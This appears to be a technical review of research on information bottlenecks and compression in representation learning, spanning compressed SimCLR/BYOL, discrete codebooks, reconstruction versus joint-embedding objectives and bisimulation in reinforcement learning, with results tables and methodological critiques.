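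For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Alemi and colleagues added new layers on top of the last internal representation of a trained network with 80.4% accuracy. Without a bottleneck, the new layers reduced accuracy to 78.75%. With noise but no penalty on information, accuracy was 78.87% and the code held over 10,000 bits. With a penalty of β = 0.01, accuracy was 80.12% and the code held about 45 bits. Compression recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding the layers, but it didn't improve on the original network. The 45-bit code was also still far from minimal, since identifying one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits.

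They also attacked the networks by making small changes to images so that each network would label them "soccer ball". The attack succeeded on every image against the original network but on only 17 of 30 against the compressed one. The compressed network still mislabelled the other 13 images, but not as soccer balls.

Fischer and Alemi tested more ordinary changes. Without data augmentation, their bottleneck cut the ImageNet error of a ResNet-50 from 24.0% to 22.8%. On images with added pixel noise, the error fell from 71.3% to 65.4%. It fell from 96.8% to 94.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them. They chose the compression strength by accuracy on unaltered test images, so they did not tune it to the altered ones. Compression also helped when they combined it with data augmentation or used larger networks.

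### Compressing SimCLR and BYOL

In those experiments, the label determined which information to keep. *Compressive Visual Representations* (Lee, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) applied the conditional bottleneck to two methods that learn from images without labels. Both methods first make two altered copies of each image by randomly cropping, flipping, blurring and recolouring it. SimCLR trains an encoder to give the two copies similar codes and to give copies of different images different codes. BYOL trains a network to predict, from one copy, the code that a slowly updated version of the same network gives to the other copy.

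To add compression to these methods, Lee and colleagues used one copy as the input X and the other in place of the label Y. I(X;Z|Y) is then the information in the code Z about the first copy that the second doesn't provide, such as the exact crop or tint. A photograph's background usually appears in both copies, so the penalty does little to make the encoder discard it.

Both methods produce codes of length one, so each code is a point on a sphere. Lee and colleagues added noise around that point and penalised information as Fischer had. Because the noise has a fixed size, the penalty in SimCLR depends only on the angle between the codes of the two copies, and is lowest when the codes coincide. The penalty therefore encourages the two codes to move closer together, adding to the same effect from SimCLR's original objective.

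After training, Lee and colleagues froze the encoder and fitted a linear probe on labelled ImageNet images. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. An epoch is one pass through the training images. The wide network has twice as many channels per layer.

| Network and training | SimCLR | Compressed SimCLR | BYOL | Compressed BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 300 epochs | 69.1 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
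| ResNet-50, 1,000 epochs | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50, 1,000 epochs | 74.5 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 78.8 |

Compressed BYOL reached 76.0% with the standard ResNet-50 after 1,500 epochs, close to the 76.5% of a network trained with labels. Compression itself added 1.4 points in the fair comparison, with both versions trained for 1,000 epochs.

Compression helped more when labels were scarce. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, it raised the accuracy of BYOL's probe from 55.5% to 60.6% and that of SimCLR's from 49.3% to 51.1%. This fits the idea behind the sample-size theorems, that a readout needs fewer examples when a code makes fewer distinctions.

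To test distribution shift, Lee and colleagues applied the probes fitted on ImageNet to seven other test sets with the same labels. These results are for the standard ResNet-50 after 1,000 epochs:

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | SimCLR, without → with compression | Gain | BYOL, without → with compression | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Images that an earlier network got wrong | 1.3 → 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 → 2.3 | 0.7 |
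| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and other corruptions | 35.0 → 36.8 | 1.8 | 42.7 → 45.1 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-R | Changes in style, such as drawings | 18.3 → 19.6 | 1.3 | 24.4 → 25.8 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-v2 | A new collection made by the same procedure | 57.7 → 58.7 | 1.0 | 62.1 → 63.9 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-Vid | Video frames | 63.8 → 64.7 | 0.9 | 67.9 → 70.8 | 2.9 |
| YouTube-BB | Video frames | 57.3 → 59.5 | 2.2 | 60.7 → 63.6 | 2.9 |
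| ObjectNet | Unusual viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds | 18.7 → 20.8 | 2.1 | 23.4 → 25.5 | 2.1 |

Compression helped in all fourteen comparisons. The average gain on the shifted sets was 1.3 points for SimCLR and 2.0 for BYOL, compared with 0.9 and 1.4 on ImageNet. That is about 1.5 points on the shifted sets for each point on ImageNet. Switching from SimCLR to BYOL without compression gained about 1.25 points on the shifted sets for each point on ImageNet. Most of the improvement under shift is therefore what one would expect from any better representation, and only a small part looks specific to compression.

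Lee and colleagues also fitted new readouts for compressed and uncompressed SimCLR on eleven data sets with other classes. Compression helped on all of them, by 0.5 points (on photographs of scenes, for example) to 3 points (on models of car). The encoder had to predict another copy of the image, so anything that survives cropping and recolouring counted as relevant. That is much more than a class label would preserve, which would explain why compression did not cause the drop that the two-bit example might have led us to expect.

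Lee and colleagues fitted the probe to a layer of 2,048 numbers that comes before the noisy code. Information can only be lost between that layer and the code, so the layer may contain a lot of information that the code lacks. The experiments therefore show that training with a compression penalty gives better representations, but not that those representations contain fewer bits.

### Noise, the penalty and smoothness

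Varying β separates the effect of the penalty from that of the noise. Lee and colleagues varied it for SimCLR trained for 300 epochs. The last column gives the mean over the seven shifted test sets.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Mean of shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no noise | 69.0 | 32.9 | 35.0 |
| Noise only, β = 0 | 69.7 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| β = 0.01 | 69.7 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| β = 0.1 | 70.1 | 36.1 | 35.9 |
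| β = 1 | 70.2 | 36.7 | 36.5 |
| β = 1.5 | 69.7 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Noise alone produced slightly more than half of the average gain under shift, and about three quarters of the gain on corrupted images. Lee and colleagues describe β = 0 as having no explicit compression, but the noise still limits information. Because the codes lie on a sphere, the encoder cannot offset the fixed-size noise by spreading them further apart, whereas Alemi and colleagues' encoder could shrink its noise when information was not penalised. The noise may therefore help through compression or through a more general benefit of training with random disturbances, and this experiment can't show which.

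For BYOL, the improvement seems to come from the penalty. Accuracy stayed at 72.8% with an extra layer, and with both the layer and noise, but rose to 73.6% when the penalty was added. The noise was much weaker than in the SimCLR experiments, which may be why it had no effect without the penalty. Compressed BYOL also used a slightly higher learning rate and a small additional network to compute the reference distribution. However, Lee and colleagues had searched for a better learning rate for ordinary BYOL and found none.

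Cropping also controls what a code keeps, because small crops of the same image have less in common. When Lee and colleagues raised the minimum crop size from 8% to 50% of the image, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 61.4% for ordinary SimCLR and from 70.2% to 64.3% for compressed SimCLR. The compression penalty helped more when the crops removed less, so compression and cropping seem to have partly the same effect.

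Lee and colleagues suggest that compression helps by making the encoder smoother, so that a small change in the image causes only a small change in the code. The standard measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If the output is the noisy code's distribution p(z|x), and Δx is the difference between the two copies, then approximately

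L² ≥ D[p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x + Δx)] / ‖Δx‖².

The compression penalty in SimCLR is almost the same divergence, taken in both directions, so reducing the penalty lowers the right-hand side. An encoder whose output changes less under cropping and recolouring may also change less under blur or pixel noise.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proof. The right-hand side is a lower bound on L², so lowering it does not necessarily lower L. Training also covers only the changes that the alterations produce. The argument does not apply directly to BYOL, because BYOL uses different encoders for the two copies, yet compression improved BYOL more than SimCLR.

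### When compression goes too far

All these methods fail when compression is strong enough. Sometimes the code is too small to identify the class. Alemi and colleagues found that error on the digits rose sharply once the code had less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten classes. In other cases, training fails. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and those with the strongest compression did no better than chance. They could compress larger networks further, and starting with almost no compression and increasing it gradually also helped. Lee and colleagues saw training collapse at β = 2, only twice the best value.

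*What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) indicates that part of the problem comes from learning what to encode and how much to discard at the same time. For Gaussian data, it proves that the best code uses the same directions of the input at every level of compression, and only the strength with which it transmits each direction changes. One can therefore train an encoder once, freeze it, and add a separate compressor for each bit budget. On four datasets of digits and small photographs, averaged over eight budgets, this gave 65.6% accuracy, against 57.3% for bottlenecks trained end to end. Almost all of the advantage came at strong compression, where the end-to-end networks collapsed. Their failures are therefore not good evidence that the task needed the discarded bits.

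Other recent results also favour weak compression. In *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026), a weight of about 0.01 on the main compression term was the most robust setting. At 0.1 or 1, the networks tolerated much less variation in their other settings, and too large a weight in a second stage of training made predictions worse than always guessing the average. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) tested networks whose units communicate by pulses. Their accuracy on noisy inputs hardly depended on β. Weaker compression was generally better as the noise grew, although moderately stronger compression sometimes helped at the highest noise levels. Fischer and Alemi reported a stronger effect for corrupted photographs.

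*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) uses a conditional bottleneck to shorten the reasoning text that language models write before answering. Its milder setting raised accuracy in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Individual gains on competition mathematics were about the size of the statistical error, so the consistency is more persuasive than any one result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one model fell from 40.9% to 39.4%, while a competing method of shortening its reasoning lowered its score by 4.1 points. These results support the broader case for compression only by analogy, because shorter reasoning is not the same as a smaller internal representation.

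### Codes with a finite vocabulary

Another way to build a bottleneck is to replace each code with an entry from a finite list. An entry from a list of 1,000 can carry at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, and if the network uses only eight of the entries, each can carry at most 3 bits. Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, used such lists to study how much detail suits a given task. Their encoder computes a vector, then picks an entry at random, with entries near the vector much more likely than distant ones. Training rewards correct labels and good reconstructions of the input, and an adjustable penalty on the entropy of the choice leads the network to use fewer entries.

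Researchers trained encoders on detailed labels, such as ten kinds of clothing, then gradually increased the compression penalty until the codes were useless, saving encoders along the way. They then fitted new readouts for coarser labels, such as tops, shoes and everything else. With one labelled example per coarse class, accuracy on the clothing task peaked at about 70% at a medium level of compression. A detailed code used several entries for one kind of item, such as two for different types of handbag, so a single example couldn't cover them. A very compressed code used the same entry for shirts, coats and dresses, although the new task put dresses in a different class from shirts and coats.

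The peak depended on the task and the number of labels:

- With 50 examples per class, the most detailed codes were close to the best, because a readout could learn which entries belong together.
- In a task that grouped 100 kinds of object into 20 categories, accuracy fell steadily with compression. Some of the categories, such as two for different sorts of vehicle, don't match the similarities that an encoder would find for itself.
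- When the task was to recognise 1,010 species and labels were plentiful, continuous codes did better than codes from a list.

How a code loses information also mattered. When Peng and colleagues penalised an estimate of I(X;Z) instead of entropy, performance with few labels was much worse. In the 20-category task with one example per class, accuracy was at most about 14%, against 38% with the entropy penalty. They found that the entropy penalty reduces the number of entries in use, so similar inputs share one. In a related network, penalising information left many entries in use and made the choice among them more random. Both penalties reduce information, but only merging similar inputs lets a readout apply one labelled example to many of them. This supports Conklin's argument that the benefit comes from grouping inputs that play the same role.

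All the new tasks merged classes that the encoder had already learned to distinguish. Peng and colleagues assumed that the original labels contained everything a new task would need, which rules out the main danger of compression, that it discards something needed later. Even under that assumption, someone has to choose how much to compress. Testing each encoder on held-out examples was unreliable with few labels, so they asked people to choose. In a study with four groups of 20 participants, those who saw pictures of these encoders' entries picked the best of four encoders for the clothing task 55% of the time. Those who saw only a graph of reconstruction error and those who saw pictures of the related network's entries each did so 10% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The instructions told participants to prefer the fewest entries that could still separate the categories, so the study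 shows that people can apply this rule to some pictures, but not that they would think of it themselves.

### Is a bottleneck necessary?

Rajpal and Goodman (2026) claim in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* that a bottleneck is necessary for generalisation, not merely useful. Their networks predict the next step of a moving system. Each system has three underlying variables that follow fixed equations, like the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. They use a random rotation to turn the three variables into ten observed ones, then add some noise. The network has to predict all ten.

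The observations enter a reservoir, a recurrent network of 500 units whose random connections never change. A trained linear layer, the bottleneck, reduces the 500 activities to a few numbers, and a linear readout turns these into a prediction. Rajpal and Goodman trained the network on three systems under many rotations, then tested it on new rotations of those systems and on three systems not used in training. The network predicted both well, with similar error on each, but when it had no bottleneck it failed both tests despite fitting the training data.

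Rajpal and Goodman also varied the width of the bottleneck. Error on new rotations and new systems fell until the width reached ten, the number of observed variables, and rose only slightly beyond that. If generalisation came from reducing each system to its essentials, we might expect a width of three to work best. They note that activity in the wide bottleneck is still close to three-dimensional for each system, and they call the representation overcomplete.

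Narrower layers do badly because a linear readout with k inputs can only make predictions within a k-dimensional subspace of the ten observed dimensions, and its weights fix that subspace. A new rotation can point the system in any direction, so on average only k/10 of the system's variation falls inside the subspace. With a bottleneck of width three, the readout therefore misses about 70% of the variation.

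A bottleneck of width ten doesn't restrict the network. Without it, the readout multiplies the 500 activities by a 10 × 500 matrix. The bottleneck adds a second multiplication, by a 10 × 10 matrix. The product of the two matrices is still a 10 × 500 matrix, and it can be any 10 × 500 matrix because the 10 × 10 one can be the identity. The same prediction rules are therefore available with or without the bottleneck.

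The improvement must then come from how the network finds its weights. The bottleneck is trained by gradient descent on many random rotations, while the readout is fitted in one step by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Adding the bottleneck therefore adds a trained layer and changes which weights the penalty affects. Rajpal and Goodman also tuned the reservoir's settings to reduce error on unseen rotations and used the same settings throughout, which may have favoured one design. A better control would train the direct 10 × 500 readout by gradient descent on the same rotations. Without that control, the experiment shows that learning a representation helped, but not that the representation had to be narrow.

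Rajpal and Goodman's second question was what kind of representation the network learns. They used a measure of emergence, the extent to which a summary of a system predicts its own future better than the system's parts do:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_i I(Y_t^i; V_{t+1}).

V_t is a three-dimensional summary of the bottleneck at time t, and Y_t^i is the activity of reservoir unit i. The usual illustration is a flock of birds, whose centre may predict the flock's path better than individual birds do. With 500 units, the sum counts shared information many times, so Ψ is usually negative and only changes in it are informative.

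During training, prediction error fell steadily while Ψ first fell and then rose. Trained networks whose representations better predicted their own future had lower error. After Rajpal and Goodman controlled for this, error was also lower in networks whose individual units predicted less. These correlations don't show whether a network could generalise without an emergent representation.

Rajpal and Goodman looked for the same pattern in recordings from eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze over eight sessions. The recordings covered the hippocampus, which is important for navigation, and the medial prefrontal cortex. For each session, they trained a small network with a bottleneck to predict the rat's next position and velocity from the activity of one region. Ψ again fell and then rose, and it reached its minimum before the network's prediction error did.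 But the bottleneck was in the network used for the analysis, not in the rat's brain, and the rats did not face a new maze or a new rule, so we can't tell from these recordings whether compression helps rats generalise.

In a follow-up, *Invariance before structure* (2026), Rajpal and Goodman asked whether reservoirs with different settings lead to the same representation. Their new measure, Λ, is 1 when the representation carries no detectable trace of those settings and 0 when it carries as much as the reservoir's own activity. During training, Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 and was halfway there by about epoch 8. Ψ was halfway through its recovery about 32 epochs later.

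The follow-up included controls with nothing useful to learn, in which the target was either scrambled in time or taken from another sequence. Λ still rose to about 0.85, and Ψ still dipped but did not recover. Rajpal and Goodman had earlier described the dip as a memorisation phase. Since the dip also occurs with scrambled targets, it does not by itself show that a network will go on to generalise. The recovery is more informative, because it appeared only when the network could learn the system's behaviour over time. Every network in the follow-up had a bottleneck of width ten, so the follow-up did not test whether the bottleneck is necessary.

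## Experiments that compare reconstruction with its alternatives

Researchers can limit how much information a code holds by adding a bottleneck, or they can leave the code's size alone and change the training objective. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct every pixel of its input, while other objectives allow the code to discard some of the input. But an autoencoder with a narrow code also loses information, so comparing reconstruction with other objectives mostly tests which information a code should lose, and only indirectly whether it should lose any.

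### What an autoencoder learns first

In the earlier calculation, a code that minimised squared error used all its bits for brightness and none for the label. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether something similar happens with real photographs. They used principal component analysis, which ranks directions in pixel space by how much a set of images varies along them. A linear autoencoder whose code has k numbers keeps exactly the top k directions. In photographs, the high-variance directions are mostly broad patches of light and colour, and the low-variance ones are mostly edges and fine texture.

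Balestriero and LeCun trained and tested a small classifier on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, after removing some directions of pixel variation from every image. The classifier reached 45% accuracy when the images kept only the top directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance. It reached 55% when they kept only the bottom directions, which held 20% of the variance and so matter less for squared error.

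The two sets of directions do not hold equal amounts of information, though. Most of the variance in photographs lies in a few directions, so the bottom set contains far more directions, and each may add a little information about the class. The result shows that variance is a poor guide to which directions help with classification, but the high-variance directions are still useful, since 45% accuracy is far above chance.

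When Balestriero and LeCun trained autoencoders, the networks learned the high-variance directions in the data first and the low-variance directions exponentially more slowly. This could explain why masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of an image, need such long training. Their codes are still becoming more useful for classification after 1,600 passes through ImageNet.

These results suggest that a plain autoencoder drops fine detail early, even though much of the information about the class is in that detail. This differs from the common objection that reconstruction fills a code with needless detail.

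Reconstruction and classification conflicted more when there were more classes or the pictures were more realistic. For pictures without a background, a code with a fifth as many dimensions as the input served both goals well. On TinyImageNet, a linear measure of agreement between the goals rose only in proportion to the code's number of dimensions, so complete agreement required a code with as many dimensions as the image.

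A code that rebuilds its input well may still be hard to use. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, with one of each pair also trained to predict the class from its code. Reconstruction errors were nearly the same within each pair, but for a given error, classification accuracy could range from 50% to almost 90%. Naming one of ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits, a tiny fraction of what it takes to rebuild a photograph, so training a network to reconstruct images does little to make the class easy to read from the code. The better codes did better because labels had guided their training. As far as squared error can measure, they had discarded no more of the image than the others.

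### Why masking helps and Gaussian noise does not

One can guide an autoencoder without labels by giving it a damaged image and training it to rebuild the original, as in a denoising autoencoder. Balestriero and LeCun credit one form of damage, masking, with raising the ImageNet accuracy of masked autoencoders from about 50% to 74%. For linear networks, they proved that another common form, adding the same amount of Gaussian noise in every direction, has no effect on how well the code supports any later task.

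A short calculation shows why. Suppose the images have variance v along some direction and the damage adds variance a. A linear denoising autoencoder ranks directions by the score

v² / (v + a).

If a is the same for every direction, the score always increases with v, so the ranking is the same as without noise. Masking disturbs some directions more than others and can therefore change the ranking.

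Masking does not always improve the agreement between reconstruction and classification. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, it helped for CIFAR-100, where agreement had been poor. It reduced agreement for a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where agreement was already good, unless the hidden patches were single pixels. The best patch size also varied between data sets, so choosing it well requires some knowledge of the task.

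### Predicting codes instead of pixels

Joint-embedding methods, such as SimCLR and BYOL, compare the codes of two altered copies of an image without reconstructing the image. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, which belong to the same family, predict the code of one part of an image from another part.

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out exactly what each approach learns when the networks are linear. If the directions vary independently, reconstruction ranks them by the score given above. Joint embedding ranks them by

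v / (v + a),

where a is now the variance that the alterations add. This is the share of the variation among altered copies that comes from the images themselves. It does not depend on units, because recording a quantity on a finer scale multiplies v and a by the same factor. The reconstruction score does depend on units, for the same reason that squared error does.

Suppose a code can hold only one number, and it must choose between a label coordinate with variance 1 and a nuisance such as brightness. If the alterations unintentionally add a variance of 0.5 to the label coordinate, it scores 0.67 under either method. To keep the label coordinate, the designer has to disturb the nuisance until it scores below 0.67. The table gives the variance that the alterations must add to the nuisance.

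| Variance of the nuisance | Needed for reconstruction | Needed for joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | More than 112.5 | More than 4.5 |
| 0.25 | None | More than 0.125 |

Reconstruction is safer when the nuisance is weak, because it ignores weak signals without help from the designer. Joint embedding needs much less help when the nuisance is strong. In this example, the advantage shifts from reconstruction to joint embedding once the nuisance has more variance than the label coordinate. Both methods reduce two numbers to one, so they discard the same number of dimensions.

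Van Assel and colleagues proved that more unlabelled data cannot make up for badly chosen alterations in either reconstruction or joint embedding. In supervised training, more data can make up for them, because the same label appears with many values of the irrelevant variation. The researchers recommend reconstruction when the irrelevant variation is weak and little is known about which alterations would help, and joint embedding otherwise. They expect the irrelevant variation to be strong in most real data.

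They then compared three deep networks on corrupted versions of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. BYOL and DINO use joint embedding, and MAE is the standard masked autoencoder. The table gives linear-probe accuracy, in per cent, at the mildest and most severe levels of corruption.

| Corruption | BYOL | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 66.7 → 58.7 | 68.7 → 60.2 | 64.9 → 46.8 |
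| Gaussian noise | 67.2 → 56.4 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 61.6 → 44.8 |
| Zoom blur | 70.1 → 63.8 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 64.1 → 51.3 |

On average, the masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its accuracy between the two levels, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. This agrees with the theory, but a comparison of three networks can't isolate the effect of the objective from other differences, such as BYOL's different architecture. The theory also concerns networks trained on data that already contains the irrelevant variation, so the experiment is better evidence about strong irrelevant variation than about a shift between training and use.

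A linear probe may also be an unfair test of reconstruction. Balestriero and LeCun cite a masked autoencoder whose ImageNet accuracy rose from 70% to 84% when its encoder was fine-tuned, or trained further with labels. The encoder still receives the pixels during fine-tuning, so it can learn to extract information that its old code lacked. The improvement therefore shows that reconstruction was a good starting point, but not that the frozen code already contained the information the classifier needed. Someone who plans to fine-tune has much less reason to avoid reconstruction than someone who needs to use the code as it is.

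### Compressing two senses together

Joint embedding needs a designer to choose the alterations. An animal or a robot with several senses gets different views of the same object without anyone choosing them. A person holding a cup learns its colour only by sight, its temperature only by touch, and its shape by both. Wilmot, Baldassarre and Triesch (2021), in *Learning Abstract Representations through Lossy Compression of Multi-Modal Signals*, argue that a small autoencoder trained on both senses should keep the shape first, because it helps to rebuild both signals.

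The first test of this idea used artificial data. Two "senses" had four random numbers in common, and each had four private ones. Random networks turned each sense's eight numbers into 80 inputs. An autoencoder then encoded all the inputs together, and separate readouts estimated the original numbers from its code. Keeping all the original numbers would take 12 dimensions. At every code size, the readouts recovered the shared numbers more accurately than the private ones, and the difference was larger when the code had fewer than 12 dimensions. Adding senses also increased the difference.

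Variance matters here too, but this time it favours the useful information. A shared number with variance 1 contributes to both senses, so losing it adds about twice as much squared error as losing a private number with variance 1. But losing a private number with variance 9 would add even more. Wilmot and colleagues gave all their sources the same variance, so their artificial data could not reveal this problem.

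The second design avoids this problem. One network predicts touch from sight, another predicts sight from touch, and an autoencoder then encodes only the predictions. Information private to one sense cannot be predicted from the other, so the first step removes it, however much it varies. In the experiments, readouts of the private numbers did little better than guessing, even when the code was wide. Their error levelled off at around 0.8, where guessing gives 1.

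One might expect to get the same result by making the information bottleneck symmetric. Wilmot and colleagues show that the obvious way fails. Adding the objective for predicting Y from X to the one for predicting X from Y gives

(1 − β) [I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z)].

Minimising this removes all information about both senses if β is below 1 and keeps as much as possible if β is above 1, so no value of β makes it keep only what the two senses share.

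Wilmot and colleagues also simulated two robot arms side by side. A camera saw both arms, while the position and speed sensors covered only the right one. The plain autoencoder recovered the left hand's position only when its code had more than 14 dimensions, by which point it already held the right arm's sensor readings. The prediction-based design left out most of the left arm's position at every code size. It also lost part of the right arm's position, because the camera could not see some of the joints. The plain autoencoder kept shared information first, with one exception. It recovered the right arm's speed very well, although single camera frames don't show speed. Wilmot and colleagues attribute this to speed's low entropy, which meant that it took up little of the code's capacity.

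These experiments measured what information the codes kept, but did not test the codes in new situations. Wilmot and colleagues suggest that information shared between senses may be especially useful in new situations, since a grip that suits one cup will suit others of the same shape, whatever their colour. They also accept that an agent has several senses because it needs information that only one of them can provide, such as the temperature of a cup of tea it is about to pick up.

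### States that lead to the same rewards

In reinforcement learning, rewards can determine which information is relevant. An agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It tries to learn a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over time. A state abstraction sorts the states into groups, and the agent treats all the states in a group alike.

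Bisimulation is a strict rule for forming the groups. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if, for every action a and every group G,

R(s₁,a) = R(s₂,a) and P(G|s₁,a) = P(G|s₂,a).

R is the reward, and P(G|s,a) is the probability that the next state will be in group G. The second condition makes the grouping depend on future rewards as well as immediate ones. A driver with a full tank and one with an almost empty tank may be earning the same reward now, but their states belong in different groups because the second driver will soon be stranded. The colour of the car in front never affects the reward, so states that differ only in that colour can share a group.

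*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting groups as a minimal sufficient statistic of current and future reward. This is again a minimal sufficient representation, with rewards as the target.

Exact equality is too much to ask when rewards vary continuously, because a difference of a millionth would separate two states. The usual remedy is to measure how far from equal they are:

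d(s₁,s₂) = max over a of [(1 − c) |R(s₁,a) − R(s₂,a)| + c W(s₁,s₂,a)].

Here c is a number between 0 and 1 that weights the future, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. This is the least average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The definition of d is therefore recursive, like the rule it replaces.

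Merging states that are within ε of each other changes the value of a state by at most

2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)),

where value is the total reward that the best policy can expect and γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces the worth of a reward. This is a weak guarantee for an agent that plans far ahead. If γ and c are both 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.005.

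### Control with distracting backgrounds

Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder so that the distance between the codes of two observations matched an estimate of d for the agent's current policy. They compared this method with several others at controlling simulated bodies from images alone. The bodies had to walk, run or spin an object in front of a plain background, moving coloured circles or natural video. One of the other methods, SLAC, learns to predict what will happen by reconstructing images.

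SLAC generally did best with the plain background. Almost everything that changes in those images is relevant to the task, so a code that can rebuild them contains little irrelevant information. The bisimulation method performed about equally well with all three backgrounds, while the other methods got worse. With natural video, it did substantially better than the others, including a version of the same network trained with a reconstruction objective instead.

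They also tested the methods in a driving simulator with realistic clouds, shadows and buildings. The bisimulation agent drove an average of 179 metres before the end of an episode. SAC, which learns directly from rewards with no separate objective for its representation, averaged 123 metres. DeepMDP, which learns to predict its own next code and the next reward, averaged 107 metres, though its crashes were less violent than the bisimulation agent's. Agents trained with reconstruction did poorly. These results come from only three training runs per method.

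Two further experiments tested generalisation. Agents trained in front of moving circles could still control their bodies in front of natural video, which they had never seen. New agents could also learn to stand and run using an encoder that had been trained for walking and then frozen. Zhang and colleagues proved that an ideal bisimulation code can support any new reward that depends only on causes of the old one. They point out that the same theory implies a limit, since a code learned for walking would omit objects that the robot might later have to pick up.

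### A larger comparison

Later experiments cast doubt on whether bisimulation distances were responsible for the earlier success. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five methods based on bisimulation or similar distances with two that use no such distance, SAC and DeepMDP, in 370 combinations of task and distraction. Zhang and colleagues' method was consistently the worst of the seven, while SAC and DeepMDP were competitive throughout. The comparison included no method that reconstructs images, so it gives no reason to prefer reconstruction.

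To measure how well an encoder ignores distractions, Luo and colleagues compared two average distances between codes. Pos is the distance between observations that show the same task state with different distractions, and Neg is the distance between observations drawn at random. Their score is

(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

It equals 1 if changing the distraction never changes the code. The argument for discarding information requires the distraction to be absent from the code in nearly this sense.

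They then trained separate encoders that had no influence on the agent's behaviour. Encoders trained only to match a distance ignored some of the distraction, but those trained only to predict their own next code ignored more, and adding a distance objective to self-prediction generally didn't help further. Self-prediction favours dropping random noise because a code without it is easier to predict. This reasoning doesn't apply to a distracting video, whose next frame may be quite predictable.

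Adding layer normalisation, a simple step that rescales the numbers in each code to a standard mean and spread, also made a large difference. On a hard task in which a simulated finger turns an object, it raised DeepMDP's reward from 168 to 926 out of a possible 1,000. DeepMDP then performed about as well as SimSR, the best of the distance-based methods on these tasks, which already normalised its codes and also used self-prediction. Zhang and colleagues' method stayed below 100 on the finger task with or without layer normalisation.

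Theory and practice differ partly because the practical methods compare states under the agent's current policy. The strict definition of bisimulation considers every action, which takes too much computation. If the policy reacts to the background, two states that differ only in their background can lead to different actions and different rewards. The encoder is then trained to represent those states differently, so it is no longer guaranteed to ignore distractions.

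Luo and colleagues also tested the agents on backgrounds not used in training. With greyscale video, the usual choice in earlier papers, even SAC lost little reward, so agents did not need a special objective to do well on it. Colour video was harder. All seven methods struggled when the background was one still image throughout training and a different one in the test. A fixed background gives an agent no evidence that backgrounds can vary. Photographing cows only in pastures causes the same problem.

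The backgrounds in all these tasks move independently of the body the agent controls and never affect the agent's reward, so they are nuisances, like brightness and unlike the grass in the cow pictures. An agent that learns to ignore them might still rely on a background that had been correlated with high rewards.

### How many states an agent needs

Rewards can settle which distinctions matter, but an agent with limited data may gain from ignoring some of those too. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this trade-off for an agent that learns from a demonstrator. Ideally, the abstraction φ would minimise

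number of groups + β × (value lost compared with the demonstrator).

This is hard to optimise directly, so Abel used a version of the information bottleneck whose target is the demonstrator's choice of action:

min H(φ(S)) + β × average of D[π_E(a|s) ‖ π_φ(a|φ(s))].

H(φ(S)) is the entropy of the groups that the demonstrator visits. The second term measures how badly a policy π_φ, which sees only the group, imitates the demonstrator's policy π_E. As in Tishby and colleagues' formula, a larger β means less compression.

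Abel's main test was a maze of four connected rooms on an 11-by-11 grid, with a reward of 1 in the far corner. At β = 0 all the squares formed a single group, and the best policy lost about 0.45 in value. Two groups were enough for a policy almost as good as the demonstrator's. At β = 1 the method found four groups, which corresponded roughly to the direction to move.

Representing a good policy is easier than learning one, so Abel then gave these abstractions to a standard learning algorithm that had no demonstrator to copy. After 100 episodes, the agent with the β = 1 abstraction had earned the most reward, ahead of agents with more compression and agents with less. After 1,000 episodes, an agent that used no abstraction had overtaken all the others. It had more to learn but could eventually find the best policy, whereas the other agents could never learn some policies because their abstractions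 ruled them out. Peng and colleagues found that the effect of compression depended on the amount of data in the same way when they fitted readouts to compressed codes of clothing.

The same approach worked less well on images from the video game Breakout. Abel trained a network with a code of 25 numbers to imitate an expert agent, but it never quite matched the expert's score, even with little compression. A separate decoder, added only to inspect the codes, could recover the paddle's position and the shape of the brick wall when compression was weak, but produced much poorer pictures when compression was strong.

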